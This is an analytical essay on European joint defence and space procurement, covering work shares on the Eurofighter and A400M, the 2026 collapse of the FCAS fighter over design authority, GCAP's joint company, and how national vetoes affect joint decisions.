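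The Challenge did change how the companies work, because each one controls its own design and chooses its own suppliers. This avoids the problem that made Europa fail. Parsonson (2026) explains in *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* that the money comes in two parts. One pays for operational launches up to 2030, but only if the company reaches orbit by the end of 2027. The other helps pay for an upgraded rocket, which the company must demonstrate by the end of 2028.

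This arrangement leads to overlap. RFA One and Miura 5 are both designed to carry about half a tonne to similar orbits, and Germany is providing most of the ESA money for both RFA One and Spectrum. ESA wants several suppliers, so some of the overlap is deliberate, but with one common fund the agency could have chosen how many rockets to support.

France put its whole subscription into launch contracts rather than development. Parsonson (2026) reports in *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* that MaiaSpace was the only company to choose this, and that ESA's director of space transportation said in October that the choice had complicated negotiations. None of the four remaining companies had reached orbit when ESA signed the first contracts, and they have until the end of 2027 to do so.

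## Work shares tied to orders in the Tornado, Eurofighter and A400M

Partners in a European combat aircraft usually get work in return for aircraft they say they will buy, years before they place the orders, whereas ESA's members get it for money they have already subscribed. All four Eurofighter governments changed their minds before ordering.

### How a promise turns into work

Suppose three countries each need 100 aircraft, so each should get a third of the work. If one declares 150, its share rises to 43 per cent, and its firms design that much of the aircraft and equip their factories to match. If its government later cuts the order to 100, the partners could recalculate the shares, but they would have to pay another country's firms to learn the job and buy the tools again. They may well leave the work where it is, in which case the country keeps 43 per cent of the work for a third of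 the orders.

Overstating an order costs money, because a country that takes 43 per cent of the development work normally pays about 43 per cent of the bill. In return it gets design knowledge and a strong claim to production work, on which governments spend more than on development. The other partners have little reason to challenge a high order figure at the start, because a large combined order makes the project easier for every defence minister to justify at home.

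The Tornado is the encouraging precedent. Britain, West Germany and Italy built it through a jointly owned company, Panavia. Heseltine recalled that the partners started with a home market of roughly 800 to 1,000 aircraft (Ritchie 2025, *Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1*), and the factories eventually built nearly 1,000, including exports. The Cold War probably helped by lasting long enough for the three governments to take most of the aircraft they had planned to buy. But by the early 1980s production had passed its peak, and the factories would have shrunk without another large project. The Eurofighter partners then adopted the Tornado's industrial arrangements with few changes.

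### Germany's missing aircraft

In June 1985, when France was still in the Eurofighter talks, ministers were close to giving Britain, France and Germany 24.5 per cent of the development work each, with 16.5 per cent for Italy and 10 per cent for Spain. Ritchie reproduces a letter in which Heseltine told the prime minister that France wanted more because its navy would also need aircraft. France left that August. Britain and Germany then took 38 per cent each and Italy 24 per cent, and when Spain joined with 13 per cent, the others reduced their shares proportionally.

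Hansard (1995), the official record of the British parliament, lists the work shares that the partners agreed in 1988 and the orders they were based on. Hansard (1998) lists the production shares, which the partners calculated from their revised orders.

| Country | Orders declared for the 1988 shares | Share of development | Orders planned by 1998 | Share of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.03% |
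| UK | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.42% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 19.52% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.03% |
| Total | 765 | 100% | 620 | 100% |

Britain's first figure may have been too high. In early 1988 the head of its armed forces questioned a planned purchase of 200 aircraft, and the RAF had to defend that number. If Britain had declared 200, its share of the work would have been 28 per cent. This doesn't prove that Britain inflated its order to win work, since by the mid-1990s the RAF was planning to buy 250 or more.

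Germany made the largest cut. The Cold War had ended, reunification was expensive, and by July 1992 the government had decided not to go on to production (Hansard, 1992). It later changed course but reduced its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140.

The cut left DASA, Germany's main aircraft company, with 33 per cent of the development work but a claim to only 23 per cent of production. Flight International reported that DASA had already lost the tail fin and a pylon, which it had expected to build when it assumed Germany would order 200 aircraft. A German executive accused the British of "playing a very tricky game". Germany had a reasonable argument, because it was paying a third of the development bill and its firms would gain less of the resulting knowledge if other countries built the parts. Britain's procurement minister accepted part of this argument and said he could agree to a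 German share of 27 or 28 per cent.

Germany settled the dispute by promising to buy more aircraft. Jeziorski, who covered the talks for Flight International, reported that the German defence minister had hesitated because a budget-conscious parliament might see a larger order as a climb-down, but in January 1996 he raised the planned order from 140 to 180. A British minister told MPs that Britain's share of production would be four percentage points higher than its share of development and that British firms would get about £9 billion of work (Hansard, 1996). An MP from Lancashire, where British Aerospace had its fighter factories, thanked the minister for responding to lobbying by the county's Conservative MPs.

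The rule had worked, in that Germany lost four percentage points of the work for cutting its order by more than its partners had. Spain also cut its order, but by less than the average, so its share rose. But the partners had enforced the rule by getting Germany to promise to buy 40 more aircraft than its defence ministry had said it needed. In 2009 Germany dropped 37 of the 180 it had ordered, according to the German broadcaster DW, which left 143, close to the 140 it had originally wanted.

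Britain cut its own order from 232 aircraft to 160. By 2011 the four governments had contracts for 472, which was 148 fewer than planned in 1998 and 293 fewer than they had declared when the original work shares were set. Britain had ordered 34 per cent of the 472 but kept 37 per cent of the work. In 1996 it had held Germany to the rule tying work to orders, but it gained most when the partners stopped applying that rule. UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds* reports that Britain will also get 37 per cent of the work on the aircraft that Germany and Italy are now buying for themselves.

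### Four assembly lines

Most large parts of the Eurofighter are each made in only one country, but each of the four partner countries assembles its own aircraft. If the partners' 472 aircraft had been divided equally, each line would have assembled 118. At the usual learning rate, assembly hours per aircraft fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, so the last aircraft on a single line would have needed about 36 per cent fewer hours than the last on one of the four. The saving applies only to final assembly, which is a small part of the cost of a fighter.

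Dividing the parts may have been more expensive. The National Audit Office examined a £3.5 billion increase in Britain's Eurofighter costs and attributed £2.2 billion of it to a mixture of inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and difficult technology, which rigid work shares made harder to handle. The auditors could not separate these causes. They also attributed 22 months of the aircraft's 54-month delay to problems with the joint arrangements and the other 32 to technical problems, which work shares again made worse. But their consultants found that production, excluding development, cost about as much as for comparable aircraft. Dividing the work therefore seems to have done most of its harm through higher development costs and delays.

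A work share can go to firms that aren't ready for it, as in Spain. In 1988 the Spanish government doubted that its companies could fill their 13 per cent share of the work in electronics and engine accessories, and suggested making up the shortfall later with ground equipment and simulators. The other governments refused to bear higher costs in the meantime. The British ambassador warned that the planned Spanish engine factory was "no more than a green field" and that Rolls-Royce would have to give the Spanish firm extensive help.

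Work-share percentages also don't determine who gets the most interesting work. Many in the German government and air force thought Britain was taking the lead on the airframe, the engine and the radar. This was one reason Germany resisted the radar that the other three partners preferred. It also worried about the cost and about the finances of Ferranti, the British firm leading the bid. The partners first asked for bids in December 1986 and settled the dispute in May 1990.

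### The A400M and its engine

Unlike the Eurofighter, the A400M military transport had a single prime contractor. In 2003 seven governments ordered 180 aircraft from Airbus Military for a fixed price of about €20 billion, so in principle the company would pay for any cost overrun. But the governments had strong views on who should make the engines.

Airbus first planned to choose between two European engines for the A400M. It put off the decision because either choice would have shut out engine makers from some of the countries that planned to buy the aircraft, according to Doyle in Flight International. In 2002 it reopened the competition, and Pratt & Whitney Canada bid about 20 per cent less than EuroProp International, a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish firms. Airbus's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, said the Canadian bid was the winner "without doubt" unless the Europeans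 made a much lower offer. FlightGlobal reported that members of the German parliament said they would not fund the aircraft if Airbus chose the Canadian engine.

EuroProp then reduced its price, and in May 2003 Airbus chose its engine, which Airbus Military's *A400M Engine Decision* (2003) describes as "an entirely new design". DW's *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own* could not establish whether EuroProp had matched the Canadian price or come only halfway. The governments may have got a reasonable deal, since the Canadian bid forced the European price down. The Canadian engine might have been late too, because it was also a new turboprop, although Pratt & Whitney planned to build it around the core of another engine.

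By early 2010 the aircraft was three years late, and its costs might have been as much as 40 per cent over the original price. EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, wanted the governments to share the bill. EADS (2010) set out the terms of the agreement they reached that March:

- The governments would pay €2 billion more for the aircraft.
- They would provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales.
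- They would waive all the damages that the company owed them for delays so far.
- They would pay some of the money earlier than planned.

EADS added €1.8 billion to the €2.4 billion it had already set aside for losses, bringing the total to €4.2 billion. A 40 per cent overrun would come to €8 billion, so the company was bearing a little over half of it and the governments most of the rest.

The fixed price therefore only partly protected the buyers. They could have refused to pay more, but DW's *Airplane rescue* (2010) reported that the deal was meant to save the project from collapse and preserve 10,000 jobs. Many of those jobs were in the countries buying the aircraft, which made a threat to cancel hard to believe. Al Defaiya's *EADS Accepts A400M Financing Offer* (2010) reported that EADS wanted assurance that the governments would not sharply reduce their orders.

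It is unclear how much of the A400M's delay came from the choice of engine. EADS claimed €500 million from the engine consortium, which claimed €425 million in return, according to AIN's *A400M Understanding Reached, EADS Declares Loss* (2010). In 2018 Airbus and the governments began renegotiating the contract again, with a new delivery schedule and a plan for finishing the aircraft's military equipment.

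### Competing for work on the F-35

The American F-35 programme tried to do without fixed work shares. Eight countries contributed about $4.5 billion to its development, from $2 billion for Britain to $125 million each for Denmark and Norway. The countries' firms bid for contracts against American firms and each other, and Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, chose the bids that offered the best value.

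The results were uneven. Canada contributed only about $150 million, but Trimble, writing for FlightGlobal, cited an estimate that Canadian firms could eventually earn $3.9 billion. Danish and Norwegian firms won little, and their governments complained. Some foreign firms never had a fair chance to compete because they could not get American permission to exchange technical data within the 30 days Lockheed Martin allowed for bids.

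The partners also agreed to forgo offsets, the contracts that a seller of weapons normally places in the buyer's country to win the sale. Lam and Cozzarin (2014) argue that Canada lost its chance to bargain over the price as well, because it planned to buy the F-35 without competing bids. The partners had some influence over requirements, but the United States made the final decisions on the design and on who could take part. In 2019 it removed Turkey, one of the original eight partners, for buying a Russian air defence system.

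Pure competition didn't last either. Lockheed Martin began to reserve some contracts for firms in partner countries that had failed to win work in open competition. La Franchi, also of FlightGlobal, reported that some partners feared this would bring back fixed shares. The American government was going to buy most of the aircraft, so it could tell its partners to accept the rules or stay out. No European government has had that much bargaining power in a joint fighter programme.

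### What governments got for the extra cost

Defenders of work shares argue that parliaments would not have paid for these aircraft without them. The clearest evidence is the A400M, for which German members of parliament openly made funding conditional on a European engine. They might have been bluffing, but Airbus took the risk seriously enough to give the European engine makers more time. In the 1990s most Social Democrats in the German parliament wanted to scrap the Eurofighter, according to The Independent. A government trying to outvote them could point to the work going to German factories.

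British officials estimated in 2011 that the Eurofighter directly supported 8,600 jobs in Britain. Such figures overstate the benefit, because many of these workers would have found other jobs. The government might also have created as many jobs for less money.

The better argument for work shares is that they preserve skills that are hard to rebuild. A country that stops designing and building fighters loses experienced engineers and suppliers, and then has to buy abroad or start almost from nothing. In the 1990s Brzoska, a researcher at the Bonn International Center for Conversion, objected that building Eurofighters in Germany was delaying the merger of Europe's aircraft industries without giving the German industry a long-term future. He was right about the delay, but the German factory has lasted longer than he expected.

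Eurofighter production has needed regular orders to continue. In 2023 Airbus and the metalworkers' union IG Metall warned Berlin that production could end by 2030 without new contracts (Breaking Defense, *Airbus, workers union warn Berlin Eurofighter production could wrap by 2030*, 2023). Two years later Germany ordered 20 more aircraft for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Airbus' *Germany orders 20 new Eurofighters to strengthen air superiority* (2025) calls the order a bridge to the next European fighter.

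These skills also make it easier for partners to split up. Britain and Italy took theirs into GCAP, while Germany and Spain took theirs into FCAS. After the joint fighter collapsed in June 2026, Asia Times reported that Germany's defence minister had named a new German-led aircraft as one option. Germany could consider this partly because it had paid for its share of the Tornado and then the Eurofighter for more than half a century.

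## Who controls the design: why the Franco-German-Spanish fighter was cancelled

France and Germany worked on their joint fighter for nine years, and Spain for seven, without building one. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017. *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma* (Noll, 2026) describes it as a response to Brexit and Donald Trump's election. A stealthy fighter was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040 and fly alongside drones, all connected by a secure network called the combat cloud. *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel) puts the expected cost at €80 billion to €100 billion.

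At the start, the governments agreed that France would lead on the fighter and Germany on a new tank that the two countries planned to develop together. Within FCAS, Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones.

### From halves to thirds

According to Zanardi and Le Roy's *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future*, Dassault and Airbus first agreed to split the fighter work equally, with Dassault as prime contractor. When Spain joined in 2019, the governments moved to three equal shares. Airbus's Spanish subsidiary took Spain's share of the fighter, which gave Airbus two thirds of the work. Dassault was still supposed to be in charge, though it had only one third.

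Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, complained about this to French deputies in April 2025. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2025), he said Dassault was outnumbered two to one, had to negotiate constantly, and could not give each job to whoever would do it best.

Trappier preferred the model of nEUROn, an experimental stealth drone that Dassault built with firms from five other countries. France paid 51 per cent of the cost, its procurement agency managed the project, and Dassault was the prime contractor. The partners all got work, but Dassault didn't have to divide it strictly in proportion to financial contributions. Trappier said the drone exceeded its requirements on a very small budget.

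This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because nEUROn was only a prototype. No air force had to maintain and upgrade it for decades, so the partners needed much less of Dassault's knowledge. France had also paid for its leadership, as it had with Ariane. In FCAS it was paying a third and based its claim to lead on Dassault's experience.

### Two phases and no aircraft

Early research began in 2020, and within a year the partners were arguing about how to continue. Merkel said in 2021 that the partners still had to settle intellectual property, the division of work and leadership. Trappier began talking about a "Plan B" in which Dassault would build the fighter alone, according to the German newspaper junge Welt. According to *FCAS*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the companies agreed on work shares and on access to each other's existing intellectual property only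 after political leaders intervened at the highest level.

That agreement allowed the next stage, phase 1B, to begin. Shephard's *FCAS is ‘on the way to first flight’, says Airbus* reports that the French procurement agency awarded the €3.2 billion contract in December 2022 on behalf of all three governments. The contract covered about three and a half years of work on the design and its components.

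In phase 2 the companies were to build a fighter demonstrator and two combat drones. The Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt Future Combat Air System* (2024) records that the partners had planned to start this phase in 2024. They were not ready, and in 2025 Dassault and Airbus did not submit the necessary bids.

By then the two companies were arguing in public. In June 2025 Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, said the partners only had to stick to what they had agreed. A month later Trappier complained that the project had three "co-co-co's" and no real leader, and that he could not choose his own subcontractors. The governments promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one. *Coalition of the Unwilling* (Tran 2026) reports that in March 2026 Trappier declared the project dead if Airbus kept refusing to work with Dassault.

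Reuters reported on 8 June that France and Germany had dropped the fighter (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Macron and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor since 2025, had discussed it at a summit in Montenegro the week before and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. They planned to keep the combat cloud. Spain had an equal share in the fighter, but Macron and Merz's decision was enough to end it. Spain's defence minister called the collapse "very worrying for Europe", according to *The FCAS Collapse and Europe’s Enduring Coordination Problem* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

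The cancellation was relatively cheap. The phase 1B contract was worth about 3 per cent of €100 billion, and phase 2 would have brought the total to almost €5 billion. Payments may have been lower than the contract value. The governments got studies, early work on new technology and a mock-up for the Paris Air Show. The demonstrators would not have flown until 2029 or 2030. The lost time was more serious, because the partners had used nine of the 23 years between the launch and 2040.

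### Why knowledge is harder to divide than work

The companies were fighting over design authority, the right to make the final technical decisions on the aircraft, with access to the knowledge behind them. Someone has to make these decisions because the parts of a fighter constrain each other. A larger weapons bay leaves less room for fuel, and a larger wing may be easier for radar to detect. If different firms design the wing, the fuselage and the controls, they will disagree about which of them should compromise. Trappier told the deputies that problems arise where one firm's part meets another's, and that managing these boundaries requires a single leader.

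Dassault wanted to choose its suppliers because a prime contractor that cannot replace a supplier has to answer for late parts without being able to move the work elsewhere. The French Senate's defence committee heard an example in late 2025, when Dassault was complaining that Airbus's German arm had failed to produce technical components for which it was responsible. The committee was reporting Dassault's side of the story, and Airbus could reply that it was defending an arrangement Dassault had accepted.

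Airbus also had reason to fear a leader that could freely choose its suppliers. Because partners usually measure work shares by value, Dassault could have kept to its third while doing the flight controls and stealth shaping itself and leaving routine metalwork to the others. Many Germans had suspected Britain of something similar on the Eurofighter. German reports in 2025 claimed that Dassault wanted 80 per cent of the work, but Tran reports that Dassault accepted the one-third share and was insisting on choosing the subcontractors.

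Manufacturing is easier to divide than knowledge because it can be moved later. If Spain builds the tail, France gives up only those jobs, and only for as long as the partners leave them in Spain. But once an Airbus engineer understands why Dassault shaped an air intake in a particular way, Airbus can use that understanding on its next fighter. Dassault still has the knowledge, but it permanently faces a stronger competitor.

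Tran describes the most valuable knowledge as the "know why" behind the "know how". Engineers can make a part from drawings and instructions, but to change it or design a different one, they also need to know which alternatives failed and what the tests showed. Contracts can restrict the use of documents, but it is hard to prove that a later design came from something an engineer learned on a joint project.

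According to Zanardi and Le Roy, Trappier asked how Dassault would be protected if it shared its know-how and the governments cancelled the programme two years later. The question was fair, since the governments did cancel it. He also warned the deputies that France could come to depend on others for things it can now do itself. Some people had told him that mutual dependence within Europe would make up for this, but he replied that a country that takes this step cannot go back. This is probably because engineers who stop designing something soon lose the skill.

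Germany had equally good reasons to want the knowledge. An air force may keep a fighter for forty years and change its weapons, software and radar several times. ICDS reports that Germany feared depending on a foreign company to repair and maintain an aircraft that Germany had helped to develop. Fiott (2026), a defence researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writes that Germany complained of being asked to pay without getting control or common technology.

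RUSI notes that Germany has a much larger defence budget than it used to but has not developed a fighter and its engine on its own since 1945, while France has the skills but is short of money. The obvious bargain was to combine German money with French skills, but it failed because Germany wanted to acquire the skills and Dassault wanted to keep them to itself. Much of the knowledge Germany would have needed to modify the aircraft in 2050 was also needed to design a rival, so the companies couldn't settle the dispute by adjusting their shares of the work.

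Zanardi and Le Roy suggest that a neutral go-between might have helped. In the Galileo programme, the competing satellite manufacturers suspected each other of trying to acquire rivals' know-how. ESA collected the sensitive information itself, passed on what each firm needed and set out who was responsible for what. This worked partly because ESA doesn't sell satellites. FCAS had no such body, and France would hardly have let one handle secrets connected with its nuclear forces. A go-between could have helped only with building the aircraft, and Germany would still have lacked the knowledge to change it later.

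### Different military needs

In February 2026, Merz gave a different reason for his doubts. He said France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from an aircraft carrier, and the German armed forces currently did not. He also questioned whether Germany would need a new crewed fighter at all.

These needs affect the design. A carrier aircraft has to be light enough for the ship's catapults and strong enough to survive hard landings on a short deck. Germany has no carrier, so it would have paid for features it did not need. France also wants to deliver its own nuclear missiles without foreign restrictions. Germany's nuclear role is to carry American bombs, and it has ordered the F-35 for that.

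The timing counts against this explanation. Fiott points out that FCAS had to meet France's needs from the beginning and that the three governments had already agreed on common military requirements. The quarrel over leadership and knowledge had also held up the project in 2021 and 2025, before Merz publicly objected. Different needs don't always require separate projects either, since the United States developed a carrier version of the F-35 alongside the others. In early 2026 Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, proposed two versions of the European fighter, but Macron insisted on one.

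Germany's priorities may have changed, however. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made ammunition and air defence more urgent than an aircraft for 2040, and the F-35 gave Germany a modern stealth fighter in the meantime. Different needs probably did more to make Merz willing to end the project than to cause the deadlock, but they also made the quarrel over control worse. Trappier said the French authorities had asked him to preserve the ability to develop a fighter for the nuclear deterrent, and a company with that duty can share less than one that is only protecting its profits.

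The French senators also pointed to an unresolved difference over exports. Dassault and the French government count on foreign sales to help pay for a fighter, and the German parliament could have blocked them. The senators criticised the partners for starting the studies before settling this or agreeing on each company's role.

### Companies that governments would not overrule

Both governments blamed the companies. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said that "our hands were tied" and that both governments would have liked to continue. But the Élysée, Macron's office, said the German authorities had concluded that they could not press the companies any further, which left the responsibility for giving up with Berlin. The German government said Merz had advised Macron not to pursue the joint aircraft.

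The companies had strong reasons to hold out. SDQuébec's *Le SCAF, un programme crucial pour la France* (2020) quotes a French Senate report that called the project "existential" for Dassault and Safran, the French engine maker, because both needed a new fighter to work on. German and Spanish firms were not in quite the same position, since Airbus still had Eurofighter orders. In February 2026, Germany's aerospace association and the union IG Metall called for two separate fighters.

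Dassault could also plausibly threaten to leave. Trappier said in March 2026 that a new French fighter would cost less than €50 billion. France's third of a €100 billion joint programme would have been about €33 billion, so by these figures going alone would cost France up to €17 billion more. The comparison is rough, because the joint figure includes the drones and the combat cloud, and Trappier had an interest in a low estimate. France has since set 2027 and 2029 milestones for its own fighter (Lausson 2026, *Successeur du Rafale*).

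RUSI explains why the two leaders had so little power over their companies. Macron was weak at home and had limited influence over Dassault. Merz depended on the CSU, the Bavarian party in his coalition, and Bavaria is home to most of Germany's combat aircraft industry. Earlier, German politicians might have given way on the fighter to protect the joint tank, which they thought their tank makers needed. But the tank makers were now growing faster than they had in decades, so Germany had less reason to concede.

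Governments fund fighters and are the main buyers, so they can impose their wishes when they agree with each other. The governments buying the A400M, for example, got Airbus to choose a European engine over the Canadian one it had preferred. But on FCAS, each government mostly sided with its own company. Berlin warned in 2025 against any change of management that favoured Dassault. French deputies said in an Assemblée nationale report on the 2026 budget that the project could go ahead only if the partners clearly recognised Dassault as leader. Franziska Brantner, a leader of the German Greens, blamed Merz's government for a lack of leadership.

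To impose a compromise, Macron would have had to make Dassault give knowledge to a German rival, or Merz would have had to make Airbus work under a French one. It is therefore misleading to say that the governments wanted a compromise and the companies stopped them. Fiott adds that no body stood above the governments to arbitrate, so every serious dispute went to the president and the chancellor, who had their own political interests.

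Of the three explanations, the fight over control of the design and the knowledge behind it has the best evidence. It held up work in 2021 and 2025 and was still unresolved in 2026. Company interests help explain why neither side gave way, but those interests were largely in the same knowledge. The evidence is limited because most of it comes from people who were defending their own side or explaining a failure.

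### A joint company for GCAP

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which Britain, Italy and Japan began in 2022, avoids some of these problems. The partners set up one company, Edgewing, to design the aircraft. BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and a Japanese company that includes Mitsubishi Heavy Industries each own a third. The three governments created a joint agency by treaty to act as the customer. Edgewing is to hold design authority for as long as the aircraft is in service, so no partner has to accept another as its leader.

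| | FCAS fighter | GCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | France, Germany, Spain | Britain, Italy, Japan |
| Customer | French procurement agency, on behalf of all three | Joint agency under a treaty |
| Company in charge | Dassault, though Airbus disputed its powers | Edgewing |
| Division between companies | One third Dassault, two thirds Airbus | Equal thirds |
| Latest large contract | €3.2 billion for about three and a half years | £4.6 billion for 18 months |
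| Planned service date | 2040 | 2035 |
| State in late 2026 | Cancelled | In design |

The joint company hasn't removed the problem of sharing knowledge. Nathan Decety, writing for the American think tank CEPA, praises GCAP's balanced management but notes that Italy has accused Britain of withholding technical knowledge from its partners. Edgewing's first engineers at its new Turin site are on loan from the three companies, and some moved there from Japan (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). Working side by side should make it easier to share knowledge. But if these engineers return to their own companies, they will take what they have learned with them, which is what Dassault feared.

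GCAP may also have held together for reasons that have little to do with its structure. No member needs the aircraft to fly from a carrier or carry a national nuclear weapon. Britain's carriers already use the F-35, and its nuclear missiles are on submarines. Britain and Italy had worked together on the Tornado and the Eurofighter. No GCAP partner has recently developed a complete modern fighter alone, as Dassault did with the Rafale, so leaving would be riskier for all of them. One failure and one unfinished project are too little evidence to tell how much of the difference is due to Edgewing.

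Money has caused more trouble for GCAP than design control has. Britain was supposed to publish its defence investment plan in 2025 but delayed it while generals and politicians fought over the budget. In April 2026 the partners gave Edgewing a three-month stopgap contract worth £686 million. Kington (2026), in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*, reports that Japan's prime minister allegedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain over the delay. On 30 June, the day the stopgap contract ran out, Britain promised £8.6 billion over four years.

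Three days later the partners signed the £4.6 billion contract, which will pay for the rest of the concept phase and more of the detailed design, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). At the exchange rates of the time, that is about €3.5 billion a year, almost four times the yearly rate of FCAS's phase 1B. But British funding is still uncertain. The defence ministry had asked for £28 billion for its whole plan and received £15 billion, of which the government had yet to find £4.7 billion. A budget dispute in one country could therefore stall the programme again, even if Edgewing runs the design well.

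New partners could also upset the balance among the current three. Preller (2026), in *What Europe's Fighter Jet Programmes reveal about Defence Coordination*, reports that Canada was seeking observer status, which would give it access to confidential information and perhaps let it join development later. Germany would be harder to add. RUSI expects German industry to demand an equal share and real influence over the requirements, which would mean reopening agreements the three partners have already made.

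By late 2026 GCAP had gone further than FCAS ever did in settling who designs the aircraft. Edgewing and the joint agency had their headquarters in Reading, the Turin site had opened in October, and sites in Britain and Japan were due to follow within months. But the fighter has not flown, no government has placed a production order, and the current contract runs until about the end of 2027. The Eurofighter partners also agreed on their work shares early, but their worst disputes began when Germany cut its order.

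## National vetoes in European defence

France and Germany could each end the joint fighter project because neither had promised to accept decisions it opposed. In May 1952 both signed a treaty that would have required them to accept such decisions on military matters.

### The European Defence Community

The other signatories were Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The six would have paid into one military budget for a joint army. An independent executive of nine people, the Commissariat, would have spent the money, bought the weapons and licensed arms exports. A council of ministers, a parliamentary assembly and a court would have supervised it. The governments still protected their own industries by requiring the Commissariat to spend between 85 and 115 per cent of each country's contribution in that country. ESA later applied a similar rule to its contracts.

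In 1950 the United States wanted to rearm West Germany, and the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed putting German soldiers into a European army so that Germany would not have its own. By the summer of 1954 four parliaments had ratified the treaty to create this army, most of them easily. Belgium's lower house, for example, passed it by 148 votes to 49.

By then support in France had weakened. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so a Soviet attack seemed less likely. Gaullists objected to merging the French army into a European one. Communists opposed any alliance against the Soviet Union, and deputies from several parties opposed German rearmament in any form. Britain was not joining, which would have left France to balance Germany almost alone.

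The new prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, asked the other five governments to limit the joint army to forces stationed in West Germany and to give every member a veto for the first eight years. They refused. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end the debate without approving the treaty. About a hundred of the 319 were Communists and their allies, so the motion would have failed without them.

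The deputies who opposed German rearmament did not prevent it. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 with the national army that Pleven had wanted to avoid. The treaty is technically still open, and Italian members of parliament proposed ratifying it in April 2025, but it cannot take effect without France.

### How a veto becomes bargaining power

Suppose seven governments are considering a joint decision. Six would gain €100 million each and the seventh would lose €50 million. If five votes are enough, the six can go ahead and the seventh bears the loss. Under unanimity, the six have to pay the seventh at least €50 million to agree. Because they would gain €600 million in total, the seventh can ask for far more than it would lose. A government that would gain from the decision can also pretend to object and ask for a payment.

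*The Joint-Decision Trap* (Fritz Scharpf, 1988) explains why such bargaining can leave everyone with bad policy. It compares the European Community with programmes that Germany's federal and state governments ran together. In both, central decisions required the member governments themselves to agree, unanimously or nearly so.

Scharpf argues that the effect of unanimity depends on what happens if governments fail to agree. When they first consider a joint policy, failure leaves each of them free to act alone, so they sign only if they all expect to benefit. Once the policy is running and they cannot easily leave, failure to agree on a change can keep it in place for as long as a single government prefers it, even if circumstances have changed and it no longer works. The others may also have given up the right to deal with the problem themselves.

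His main example is the Community's farm policy, which guaranteed high prices and so produced huge surpluses. Governments whose farmers gained had little reason to change it. Even the modest reforms of 1984 came only after Britain had threatened to leave and the policy had nearly run out of money.

Side payments can sometimes buy agreement, but Scharpf thought they would often fail. A government may believe that money cannot make up for a loss of sovereignty. It may also hesitate when a proposal's drawbacks are certain and its benefits are vague. Defence projects often raise both problems.

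Joint weapons projects usually avoid the trap because partners can leave. If they cannot agree on the next phase of a fighter, nobody signs the contract and the work stops. A veto therefore tends to delay or end a weapons project, whereas it tends to keep an existing EU policy in place. The A400M came closer to the trap, because cancelling it would have eliminated so many jobs that the governments paid more to keep it going.

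### The arithmetic of unanimity

Vetoes can block many proposals even when each state rarely objects. Suppose each of seven states accepts any given proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all seven accept is 0.95^7, or about 0.70. If five acceptances are enough, the probability of approval is the sum of the probabilities of exactly seven, six and five acceptances, which is 0.698 + 0.257 + 0.041, or about 0.996.

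A large project needs many decisions on its budget, requirements and suppliers. The chance that ten proposals all pass is about 3 per cent under unanimity and 96 per cent under the five-of-seven rule. The unanimity figure depends heavily on the number of states and how likely each is to agree.

| States | One proposal passes (95% acceptance) | Ten in a row pass (95%) | One proposal passes (99% acceptance) | Ten in a row pass (99%) |
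|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 21% | 97% | 74% |
| 7 | 70% | 3% | 93% | 49% |
| 27 | 25% | 0.0001% | 76% | 7% |

The model is too pessimistic in three ways. Governments often like or dislike the same proposals, so their answers are not independent. If all seven always accepted or refused together, a proposal would pass 95 per cent of the time even under unanimity. Governments can also offer each other side payments, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so one that blocks its partners today may need their help next year.

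States also don't usually give up after one refusal. If they can amend a proposal and try again, with the same chance of agreement each time, ten decisions among seven states take about 14 rounds in total. Most of the harm from a veto is then delay. This fits the delays that British auditors blamed on waiting for partners' approval.

In other respects the model is too optimistic. It leaves out governments that withhold approval to extract a payment. It also counts every approval as a success, although a proposal may pass only because governments have removed the useful parts. Under majority voting, an outvoted government may leave or refuse to pay.

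### Hungary and the fund for Ukraine's weapons

The EU takes most decisions on foreign and defence policy by unanimity. A government that dislikes a proposal may abstain and let the others go ahead. Leaders could move some foreign policy decisions to qualified majority voting, but only by unanimous agreement, and the treaties don't allow this for decisions with military implications.

The treaties also forbid the EU to pay for military operations from its ordinary budget, so in 2021 governments set up a separate fund, the European Peace Facility. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes it as a €17 billion fund in *European Peace Facility (EPF)*. It partly repays governments for weapons they give to Ukraine, and every payment needs unanimous approval.

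Hungary, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, blocked €6.6 billion of this money for more than two years. In 2023 it demanded that Ukraine remove the Hungarian bank OTP from a list of companies Ukraine accused of supporting Russia's war. Ukraine did so, but Hungary kept blocking the money. Orbán may have been holding out for more concessions, or he may have opposed arming Ukraine so strongly that none would have satisfied him.

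In 2024 the other governments partly got around Hungary's veto by starting to use profits from frozen Russian assets to buy weapons for Ukraine. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, argued that Hungary had no vote on this because it had abstained from an earlier decision on the profits.

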